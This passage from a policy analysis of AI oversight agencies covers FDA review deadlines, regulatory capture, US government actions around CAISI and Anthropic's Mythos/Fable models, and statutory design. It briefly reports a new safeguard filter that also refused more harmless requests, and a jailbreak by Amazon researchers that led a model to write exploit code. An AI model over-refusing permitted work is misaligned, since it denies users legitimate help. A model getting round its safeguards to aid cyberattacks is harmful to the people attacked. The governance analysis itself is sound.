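American drug law made the same change much earlier. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected or extended the period. In September 1960 the drug company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept finding the application incomplete, and each time the 60 days began again. She was still asking for more evidence in late 1961, when doctors in Europe linked the drug to severe birth defects. Kelsey was able to keep thalidomide off the American market only because the law let her restart the 60 days. In 1962 Congress required the FDA's approval before any new drug could go on sale.

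Reviews then slowed, and by the 1980s they often took more than two years. Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, under which companies pay fees that the FDA uses to hire reviewers, and the FDA commits to target dates. The FDA originally aimed to decide on 90 per cent of standard applications within 12 months and 90 per cent of priority applications within six. It later shortened the standard target to ten months. In *Food and Drug Administration* (2002), the GAO found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001.

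A drug isn't approved automatically when the FDA misses a target date. The agency still takes the dates seriously, partly because Congress has to renew the fee programme every five years. Reviewers under pressure to meet them might approve drugs they would otherwise have examined for longer.

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that FDA approvals bunched in the two months before the target dates. Compared with drugs approved at other times, drugs approved in those two months had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind. The withdrawal estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8, because few drugs are ever withdrawn.

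FDA staff disputed the data in a letter to the same journal, arguing that the study had some review dates wrong and that they couldn't reproduce the result from the agency's own records. The three researchers defended their main finding with a corrected analysis. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and other colleagues again found that drugs approved just before the deadline later had more safety problems.

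The bunching is fairly well established, but its cause is less clear. Difficult drugs may take all the available time and also turn out to be riskier, in which case the deadline itself does no harm. Even so, the result matters for AI because the FDA already bars release until it decides, and this cautious default doesn't protect reviewers from pressure to approve by a certain date. An AI agency could reduce the risk with little extra work by re-examining, after release, any model it approved in the last few days of a review.

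However, the FDA's timetable would not suit AI. A patent gives a drug many years of protected sales, so its maker can tolerate a ten-month review. Leading AI models may have successors within months, so a model held for ten months might be out of date when it is released.

### Conditions and fees

Releasing a model on conditions is a compromise between these defaults. The model could go on sale at the deadline with its weights kept private, its strongest hacking functions switched off and its logs saved for the agency. The developer would earn some revenue, and the public would face less risk than under an unconditional release. The agency should choose conditions it can check with little work, since it would be using them because it was short of staff. Approving customers one by one, as officials reportedly did for GPT-5.6, would be a poor choice for an agency with 16 unfinished reviews.

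This compromise doesn't work for a developer that wants to publish a model's weights, because no condition would bind the people who downloaded them. For those models, a law has to either allow or bar release. Barring it seems the better default for the most capable ones, since a later review couldn't undo a mistaken release.

Conditions also don't shorten the queue. In the worked example, a model would spend longer under temporary limits each year, until the limits lasted for most of its commercial life. The agency would then be regulating models by default rather than by judgement. To review every model, it needs more reviewers, and the 16 missing reviews take this many:

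16 × 24 person-weeks ÷ 26.4 weeks per person = 14.5, or 15 people

At UK AISI's spending of about $340,000 per employee, 15 more people would cost $5.1 million a year, or a fee of $85,000 for each of 60 models. A fee that covered all 55 technical staff would be about $312,000 per model, less than 5 per cent of the $7 million that Heim and Koessler estimate for a training run at 10^25 FLOP. For comparison, the FDA charged about $4.7 million in the 2026 fiscal year to review a new drug application with clinical data.

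A developer that would otherwise lose $1 million for each day of delay should be glad to pay such a fee. But it might have to pay for some time before it benefited, because the agency would first need to hire 15 specialists, and the AI Office took about a year and a half to appoint a single scientific adviser.

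## How can the judgement of flagged models be captured or politicised?

An agency with enough reviewers and a workable deadline can still decide a case for the wrong reasons. Capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates, through money, staff, information or political ties. Political interference occurs when elected leaders or their aides change the result of a review, or what the public learns about it, for reasons unrelated to the model's risk. A captured agency usually goes easy on the industry, whereas a politician may punish one company and spare its rival. Capture and political interference overlap when a company gets its way by lobbying the president instead of the agency.

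To show capture, a critic would need decisions that repeatedly favour developers against the staff's own findings, and signs that developers worked to bring this about. To show political interference, the critic would need evidence that people outside the agency overruled, delayed or suppressed its findings, or that decisions followed a company's political standing more closely than its test results. A single harsh or lenient decision proves neither, because competent reviewers disagree. Proving either requires records that agencies seldom publish: the test results, the staff's recommendation, the final decision, and a log of who contacted whom during the review.

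### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A government can do things for companies that they can't do for themselves, such as keeping competitors out or fixing prices, and the industry provides votes and campaign money in return. The public bears the cost but rarely organises against it. If a rule earns ten companies $10 million each and costs 100 million people $2 each, the public loses twice what the companies gain, but few people would spend a day opposing a rule that costs them $2.

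Stigler's evidence included the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits, and farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. Limits tended to be higher where farmers had many trucks, and where railway journeys were so long that trucks hardly competed with rail.

If the theory of regulatory capture is right, leading AI developers should welcome some regulation, because costly tests weigh more heavily on smaller rivals. Some evidence fits this prediction, since OpenAI has asked for a stronger American testing centre and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory third-party testing. But a developer that was sincerely worried about its models would ask for the same things. Almost any rule benefits some company, so benefit alone does not show capture.

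In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss ask for more proof from people who allege capture. Critics should give a defensible account of the public interest and show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted. They should also show that the industry intended the change and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused it. Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation at all, from weak capture, where regulation still helps but less than it should. They suspect that many alleged cases are weak, and weak capture calls for repairing an agency rather than abolishing it.

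### Four days in April

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct CAISSI, then called CAISI, but he lasted only four days. Transformer reported that the White House intervened to remove him, and that people attributed this partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. MeriTalk relayed a Washington Post report that the White House acted when it realised he had worked at Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the Commerce Department's milder account, in which the department selected Chris Fall instead while Burns was still onboarding, and an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve.

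Two months earlier, the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of its Claude models for domestic mass surveillance and in fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center.

The director's removal looks more like politics than a conflict-of-interest policy, though the evidence for the motive comes from unnamed sources. It is reasonable to worry that a director who has just left a developer might favour his old employer, but the usual remedy is to keep him out of that employer's cases, and the department presumably knew his career when it chose him. The centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to work at OpenAI and kept his post, though he left the company years ago and isn't the director.

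### A classified line

Anyone can look up a compute threshold and estimate whether a model crosses it. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June instead uses a classified threshold based on a test of hacking ability. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, build the test, and the NSA director determines which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others.

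Suppose the secret cutoff is 60 points, and two companies' models score 59 and 61. An official who knew both scores could move the cutoff to 62 or 58, and nobody outside would notice. To change a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the government would have to amend a public document. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2026), an annotated copy of the order, James Sanders notes that evaluators often keep their questions secret but routinely publish their results and methods. He thinks a classified process gives officials more leeway and requires much more trust.

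The order also leaves developers without a remedy, since its closing provisions state that it creates no right enforceable in court. Vivek Chilukuri, another commentator at CNAS, notes that it doesn't settle what happens if a company and the government disagree about whether a model is covered. Because the scheme is voluntary, a company could in principle ignore the government's decision, but events over the next few weeks showed how risky that would be.

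The order never mentions CAISI, although it requires the agencies to consult the head of the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). While the White House worked out the order, officials told the centre to take down its May announcement of new testing agreements with developers, according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*. Those agreements already allowed classified testing, and the centre convened a task force of national-security experts from across government (NIST, 2026). Daniel Remler at CNAS calls it "a mystery" that the centre isn't at least a co-leader of the new process.

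The most suggestive evidence of industry influence concerns the cut in the order's testing window from 90 days to 30. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as the White House's AI czar in March, reportedly persuaded Trump to hold back the earlier draft, and dropped his opposition once the window was shorter. This partly meets Carpenter and Moss's test, because the policy moved in the direction parts of the industry wanted and someone close to the industry reportedly caused the change. Showing that the change went against the public interest is harder. Sacks argued that heavier regulation would slow the United States in its race with China, and a critic would have to show that this argument was wrong or insincere.

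### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had directed the centre to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies implemented the executive order. The centre was to keep testing models internally. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's report, which named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. The order came amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Some officials complained that the executive order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

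Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the centre's public reports had warned businesses about security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). Budd accepted that the NSA had a role and wanted the two bodies to work together, and he asked the administration to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He belongs to the president's party and supported the administration's security aims, so his objection is hard to dismiss as partisan.

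The halt was narrower than some accounts suggest. The Associated Press reported in November, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre had stopped publishing its research. But CAISI (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 17 July. It found that the model's overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier, and that its safeguards were weak enough for it to help users develop cyberattacks. UK AISI lists an assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, done jointly with the centre and dated the same month. NIST's news list also includes an item on GLM-5.3, which came out in August, and a draft evaluation guide open for comment until February 2027.

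The halt therefore seems to apply to American models. The US government publishes how well Chinese models resist misuse, but these reports include American models only for comparison. This makes American developers look better, whatever the motive. It is hard to say how much the public lost, because the centre's main published evaluations in the year before the halt were also of Chinese models.

The halt is better described as political control over a testing body's publications than as capture. OpenAI had called for a stronger centre the week before, and a developer with good results would probably want the government to publish them. The halt may or may not have been justified on security grounds.

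### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

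The trigger was a report that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration held that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns.

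Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House. A regulator that acts on a company's private warning about a competitor could be serving that company. But Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so it had a lot to lose from a shutdown.

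The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer attributes the outcome to a "war of influence" among people the president listened to, including Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Lutnick was apparently less important. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) gives Lutnick a larger part, but agrees that Bessent was Amazon's contact even though he doesn't oversee AI testing. It also reports that Bessent and Cairncross disagreed over how to respond. Both accounts draw on unnamed sources, some of whom probably wanted to exaggerate or play down someone's role.

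Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place. He said none was required because Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs an export licence. The State, Defense and Energy departments don't have to approve such a letter. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said, according to S&P Global (2026), adding that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks. When committee members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISSI.

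The centre seems to have tested the model a few days before the shutdown, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Lutnick acted against the view of the government's own testers if they already thought so on 12 June, but Kessler's account could still be right if they decided this later. The centre has published nothing that would settle the question.

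On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused more harmless requests. According to DW, it had also agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* found it unclear which of these steps had changed officials' minds. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", four weeks after the president had signed an order disclaiming any mandatory approval scheme.

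### GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, those of Cairncross and Kratsios, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June. Axios' source said Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. Tom's Hardware described the conversation as a warning not to release the model without approval.

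The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that OpenAI complied but said this kind of approval process shouldn't become the long-term default. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). Transformer describes CAISI's part in both the delay and the approval as peripheral.

The delay of GPT-5.6 weakens the suspicion that the administration was simply retaliating against Anthropic. OpenAI had no comparable feud with the government, yet it faced restrictions within two weeks, which Axios' source attributed to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. However, OpenAI got a request and a conversation before its launch, while Anthropic received a letter and that same evening lost a product it was already selling. This may only be because Anthropic had released its model first, and two cases are too few to tell.

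Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the executive order's voluntary path. His statement gives developers a strong reason to follow that path even though it is formally voluntary.

### Closer to the White House

Fall resigned in July after three months. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In November the centre still had no permanent director, and NIST's director was filling in.

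Meanwhile, control of the rest of the administration's AI policy was moving towards the president. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported that Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, would head a new body that also included Bessent and Vice President JD Vance. Under the plan, Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). This risks the kind of industry capture Stigler described. Finance also has self-regulatory organisations, but the federal Securities and Exchange Commission has to approve most of their rules. Clayton knows this model because he used to chair the commission.

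Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a 12 October report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. The Information's White House source blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre, which would date the arrangement to April, the month Burns lost his job.

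The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre's officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Such interference is harder to detect when the arrangement exists only in conversation, because Congress has no order to request and staff have no rule to cite when they refuse. The White House didn't respond to specific questions about the centre.

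### The defence

The administration has a fair case for some of this secrecy. A report that explains how a model broke into a test network could teach an attacker the same method, and developers could train their models on published test questions. The NSA also has hacking expertise that a small civilian centre can't match. These arguments justify keeping questions and attack methods secret, but they do little to justify a secret threshold, or to explain why the centre can't publish a short statement that it tested a model and found its safeguards adequate.

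Those who favour moving the centre closer to the president argue that this could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Its experience in June supports them, since it was at arm's length from the White House and decision-makers largely ignored its tests. UK AISI isn't independent of ministers either, and Transformer considers its links to the prime minister's office a source of influence. But the British institute still publishes its findings, so outsiders can compare them with what ministers do.

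Shutting down a product that hundreds of millions of people use is a political decision, and voters can punish a president for it but not a laboratory director. That is a good reason for elected officials to make the final decision, but not for them to control what the testers report.

| | On the record | From unnamed sources | Feared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns's removal | Commerce replaced him during onboarding | The White House objected to his past at Anthropic | Political loyalty will decide who runs the centre |
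| Publishing | Since June, the centre's published assessments have covered Chinese models | White House officials ordered the halt | Officials are hiding bad results for American models |
| Mythos and Fable | Commerce acted without interagency review and gave Anthropic no detailed reasons | Rival advisers shaped the outcome, and CAISSI's tests hardly mattered | The government was punishing Anthropic |
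| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI limited the release at the government's request | Lutnick warned Altman not to launch without approval | Companies will trade favours for approval |
| CAISSI's reporting line | It has had no permanent director since July | Staff answer informally to the White House | The White House will alter or suppress findings |

Nobody has reported an altered test result, but the evidence shows that officials bypassed the testers and limited what they could publish, which is serious in itself. The evidence doesn't show that the industry controls the centre. The Brennan Center notes that some developers made large donations to Trump or to projects linked to him while lobbying for regulatory exemptions, but it doesn't connect any donation to a decision about a model.

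The US government may acquire a larger conflict of interest. According to the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI is reportedly considering giving the government a 5 per cent stake, under a proposal that would have other developers do the same. At the trillion-dollar valuation OpenAI reportedly hopes for, the stake would be worth $50 billion. A safety decision that cut the company's value by 1 per cent would reduce the value of the government's stake by $500 million, 50 times what Congress gives CAISSI in a year.

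### Pressure on Brussels

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, a political body. National governments nominate the Commission's 27 members, and the European Parliament can vote all of them out together. The Commission also proposes the EU's laws, negotiates its trade deals and promotes its AI industry. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government. The AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and impartially, but has no such clause for the AI Office.

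Pressure over competitiveness has been open and partly successful. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, by up to 16 months. It left the duties on general-purpose models in place, and its power to enforce them began on schedule in August 2026. Lobbying clearly influenced the proposal, but the Commission made it publicly, and Parliament and the member states could reject or amend it. They would have no such chance to overrule a quiet decision not to investigate a developer.

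The American government has directly pressured the EU over its regulation of technology companies. In February 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules and fines affected American companies. That September, the European Commission delayed a fine against Google over its advertising business for several days, reportedly because the EU's trade commissioner objected. The Commission then imposed the fine, €2.95 billion, and Trump threatened a trade investigation. In December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind much of the EU's digital law, from entering the United States.

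The Google case can support either side, since trade officials apparently held up a decision that was legally ready, but the fine went ahead. A fine against OpenAI or Google under the AI Act could meet the same objections. The EU also depends on American models in a way it doesn't depend on Google's advertising business. After the Mythos shutdown, Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation relying on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight". A government worried about losing access to a model may not want the Commission to fine its supplier.

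There is no public evidence that the Commission has dropped or softened a case against a model developer. It has had its enforcement powers for only four months, and at this stage it is hard to tell careful enforcement from timid enforcement. A clearer sign of capture or political influence would be an AI Office evaluation that raised serious concerns but led to no request for changes. The evaluation would be confidential, though, so only the developer and a few officials would know about it.

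### Safeguards

CAISI most obviously lacks a **mandate in statute**. The administration can rename, bypass or move the centre without asking Congress, and Transformer argues that the AI Security and Innovation Act would at least make it harder to get rid of. The bill also orders a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed other departments, partly because the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, exists to promote economic growth. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 over a similar conflict, because the commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

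A mandate to test wouldn't have helped much in June, though, because Lutnick was using a separate export law that gives the centre no role. Congress would also need to require any official who restricts or clears a flagged model to obtain the testers' written findings and respond to them. The official could still overrule the testers, but their findings and the official's response would be on record.

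**Fixed terms** offer limited protection against dismissal, at least in the United States. Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in June 2025 and the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics that August, both before their terms ended. The Supreme Court held in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) that the president must be able to remove the sole director of an agency with significant executive power. The ruling left more room to protect lower-ranking officers with narrow duties. A director who only tests models and reports the results would therefore have a better claim to protection than one who can block a release.

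EU law protects some regulators better than others. National data protection regulators must be completely independent, but no similar rule covers the head of the AI Office. When Hungary ended its data protection commissioner's term early, the Court of Justice ruled that this broke EU law, but only in 2014, more than two years after the commissioner had lost the job.

Publishing reasons is cheaper and probably works better. Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics within hours of a weak jobs report, but the next month's report, also weak, still came out on schedule. A testing body could commit to publishing a short finding on every flagged model within, say, 30 days of the decision, leaving out any method that would help an attacker. With a deadline, people would notice if a finding were missing.

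Reasons are also easier to compare if officials use a common scale. After the shutdown, Anthropic proposed scoring each "jailbreak", or way of bypassing safeguards, on four questions: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic says the jailbreak Amazon found would score low on the first question, since weaker models could do the same. The scale is sensible, but Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and governments would use it to judge these companies' own products. A public body should at least set the score at which it would act.

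Court review mostly protects developers against harsh decisions. In the EU, a company can ask the Court of Justice to cancel a fine. In the United States, the export-control law exempts decisions like Lutnick's from the usual procedures for challenging an agency, which leaves mainly constitutional claims. Such claims can succeed, as the judgment on Anthropic's supply-chain designation shows, but a commentator at CNAS wrote in June that the designation was still in place. The controls on Mythos and Fable lasted 18 days, too short for most lawsuits to make progress.

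Courts are little help against capture, because a developer that gets a lenient decision won't sue, and members of the public usually can't sue without showing that the decision harmed them personally. Legislators and auditors are better placed to look for leniency. They could regularly compare a confidential sample of staff recommendations with the final decisions. If the officials in charge had softened 15 of 20 recommendations and toughened none, for example, the legislators or auditors should ask them to explain.

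**Limits on moving between agency and industry** have to allow for the shortage of experts. Much of the talent at UK AISI and CAISI came from the companies they test, so a ban on hiring from developers would leave them short of people who understand the models. The research on officials who leave is mixed. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later left for private practice had generally been tougher in court, perhaps because winning cases made them more employable.

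Senior officials in the US and the EU already face a one-year ban on lobbying their former colleagues. A testing body could also keep new staff out of reviews of a former employer for a year or two, and require reviewers to wait several months before joining a developer whose model they had judged. The agency should pay them while they wait. At the AI Office's top advertised salary of $120,000, six months' pay for five departing reviewers would cost $300,000 a year.

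## Which decisions should the statute make, and which the agency?

A legislature can limit the damage a weak or captured agency does by leaving it fewer decisions, but any mistake in the statute lasts until lawmakers amend it. The legislature can settle some questions itself and leave others to the agency, and each choice affects the staff the agency needs. A law on flagged models raises at least seven such questions: where the compute threshold sits, who can change it, whether officials can add or exempt individual models, what evidence is adequate, who must prove what, who can stop a release, and who pays.

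### Setting the threshold and moving it

If the statute sets the threshold, the agency needs only a few engineers to check developers' arithmetic, and it doesn't have to defend the number because the legislature chose it. But the number is more likely to become outdated. An agency that sets its own threshold needs forecasters who follow training runs and testers who can link compute to capabilities. It can correct a bad number sooner, but it may also pick one for its own convenience. The agency in the worked example, with 16 unfinished reviews a year, could clear its queue by raising the threshold, regardless of the effect on safety.

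A single compute threshold also fits some models badly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general one, because specialised biology models need far less compute. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, proposed in 2024, had several tiers. Developers of smaller models would register them and run benchmarks, while developers of larger ones would need a permit. Each extra tier adds a different kind of work, and a biology tier is useful only if the agency has biologists. Lowering the general threshold to 10^23 instead would overwhelm the agency, since more than 200 models had already passed that level when the article appeared, compared with two in 2017.

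Heim and Koessler point out that it isn't obvious whether a threshold should rise or fall over time. It may need to fall as algorithms improve, because a smaller training run then produces the same capability. It may need to rise if models of a given size prove to pose little risk, or as computing gets cheaper, because more small developers then cross the line and supervising them costs more. The right level also depends on how many capable attackers there are and how well society can cope with them. Few legislatures have staff who can weigh all this, and few will want to do it every year.

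The EU lets the Commission change the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. The AI Act requires the Commission to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art but doesn't limit how much protection it can remove. A 2026 amendment limits a similar power more tightly. According to the text in the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026), the Commission may reduce some duties that overlap with other EU product laws, provided the level of protection doesn't fall.

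American lawmakers have mostly kept the power to set the compute threshold. In California, the Department of Technology has to advise the legislature each year, starting by January 2027, on whether to update the definitions in the state's frontier AI law. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition to replace its threshold of 10^26 operations, but the change would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it.

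The bill's testing programme would run for seven years unless Congress renewed it. If better algorithms keep halving the compute needed for a given capability every nine months, a capability that takes 10^26 operations at the start would take about 1.6 × 10^23 at the end, less than a six-hundredth as much. Even if the agency saw this happening, it would have to wait for Congress to act. California's arrangement has the same weakness, though an annual public recommendation at least makes inaction embarrassing.

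### Exceptions, evidence and proof

Under Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold or release one above it. To find models to add, it needs staff who monitor developers that have reported nothing. If there are 200 models below the threshold and a first look at each takes one person a day, the search takes 40 person-weeks, or about 4 per cent of the worked example's annual capacity, before anyone has studied a model properly. Without the power to add models, a dangerous model below the threshold stays outside the law however clear the warning signs. Officials who have this power will probably still miss most candidates, and the developers of the few models they catch may reasonably ask why they were singled out.

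If the statute names the specific tests that count as evidence, fairly junior staff can check compliance, but the list goes out of date quickly because developers' models keep outgrowing the tests. If the statute requires only "adequate" evidence, the agency needs senior scientists to define "adequate" and keep revising the definition, and different reviewers may reach different answers.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill takes an approach in between. It requires tests that "match or exceed anticipated real-world AI jailbreaking techniques", carried out by testers about as skilled as sophisticated attackers. That standard should stay relevant as attackers improve. But it would require the Department of Energy to hire some of the scarcest specialists in the field, with 90 days to set up the programme and no dedicated funding.

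The bill's list of harms would also determine whom the department has to hire. Besides weapons and loss of control, the programme would collect data on how likely a model is to cause "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". The department would need economists and competition lawyers as well as hackers and physicists, and it is hard to see what test the economists and lawyers could run on an unreleased model. The bill defines loss of control to cover any system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended. Read literally, that includes many ordinary software bugs, and department staff would have to decide which ones matter, so a long definition doesn't necessarily reduce the department's discretion.

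The statute should decide who bears the burden of proof, which matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose testing settles the matter for 42 of 60 flagged models and leaves 18 in doubt. All 18 go on sale if the agency has to prove danger, but they wait or accept limits if developers have to prove safety. An agency free to choose who bears the burden could therefore reverse the outcome for those 18 models without rewriting any rule. An agency that must prove danger also has to build the evidence itself, while one that judges a developer's case can spend its time looking for gaps in it. For the most capable models, the developer seems better placed to carry the burden, since it holds most of the information.

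### Stopping a release and paying for the work

A statute can forbid release automatically until a developer has done something easy to verify, such as filing a report. Clerks can enforce such a rule, but it lets through a dangerous model whose paperwork is complete. To stop models case by case, an agency needs testers, lawyers and a senior official willing to sign the order.

Even a mandatory government test may have little force. A proposed American framework would require CAISI to evaluate models before release, but CAISI couldn't block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, concluded that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry out the evaluations. The institute also doubted the framework's plan to build a private assessment industry from scratch. With roughly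 five frontier labs, it argued, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent.

Stopping a training run is harder than stopping a release. If a run of 10^25 FLOP costs $7 million and takes 23 days, pausing it costs around $300,000 a day in idle chips. Pausing a run ten times as large on ten times as many chips would cost around $3 million a day. Officials would need engineers who can read training records and reach a view within days. They would also be under strong pressure not to intervene, because a mistaken halt costs the developer money at once, while a mistaken decision to let training continue may go unnoticed for months.

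Legislators should also decide who pays for supervision. The EU's Digital Services Act lets the Commission charge the largest platforms for supervising them. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's fee decisions for Meta and TikTok, because the Commission had set the calculation method in the wrong kind of legal instrument. The AI Act has no such fee. Without a fee in the statute, an agency depends on a yearly budget and risks a lawsuit if it creates a charge itself.

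### Four designs compared

| Decision | EU AI Act | California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Amodei's outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force; Commission enforcing since August 2026 | California in force; New York from January 2027 | Introduced September 2025, not enacted | Published 30 November 2026 |
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption | 10^26, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | 10^26 | Companies at or near the frontier |
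| Who can move it | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | State legislatures | Secretary of Energy proposes, Congress approves | Left to the eventual law |
| Single models | Commission can add or release them | No such power | No such power | Government can act against a single model |
| Evidence | General duties and a code of practice; the AI Office judges | Developer's own published framework | Government tests | Tests by government or licensed third parties |
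| Who must prove what | Developer must rebut the presumption; Commission must justify its measures | The state must show a violation | Developer only has to take part | Probably the developer, for models that cross capability thresholds |
| Power to stop | Commission can call for restriction or recall | None for a risky model as such | Bars release if the developer doesn't take part | Covers releases and internal training |
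| Who pays | EU budget | Developers assess themselves | No funding in the bill | Developers carry the compliance costs |

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, the same day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Under the text from the California Legislature, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, and are exempt from public-records requests. The attorney general can seek civil penalties.

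California law requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so no official has to decide whether a model is safe enough. The state needs people to receive reports and lawyers to spot broken promises, but very few biologists. The likely error is that a company writes an undemanding framework, follows it, and so complies with that part of the law.

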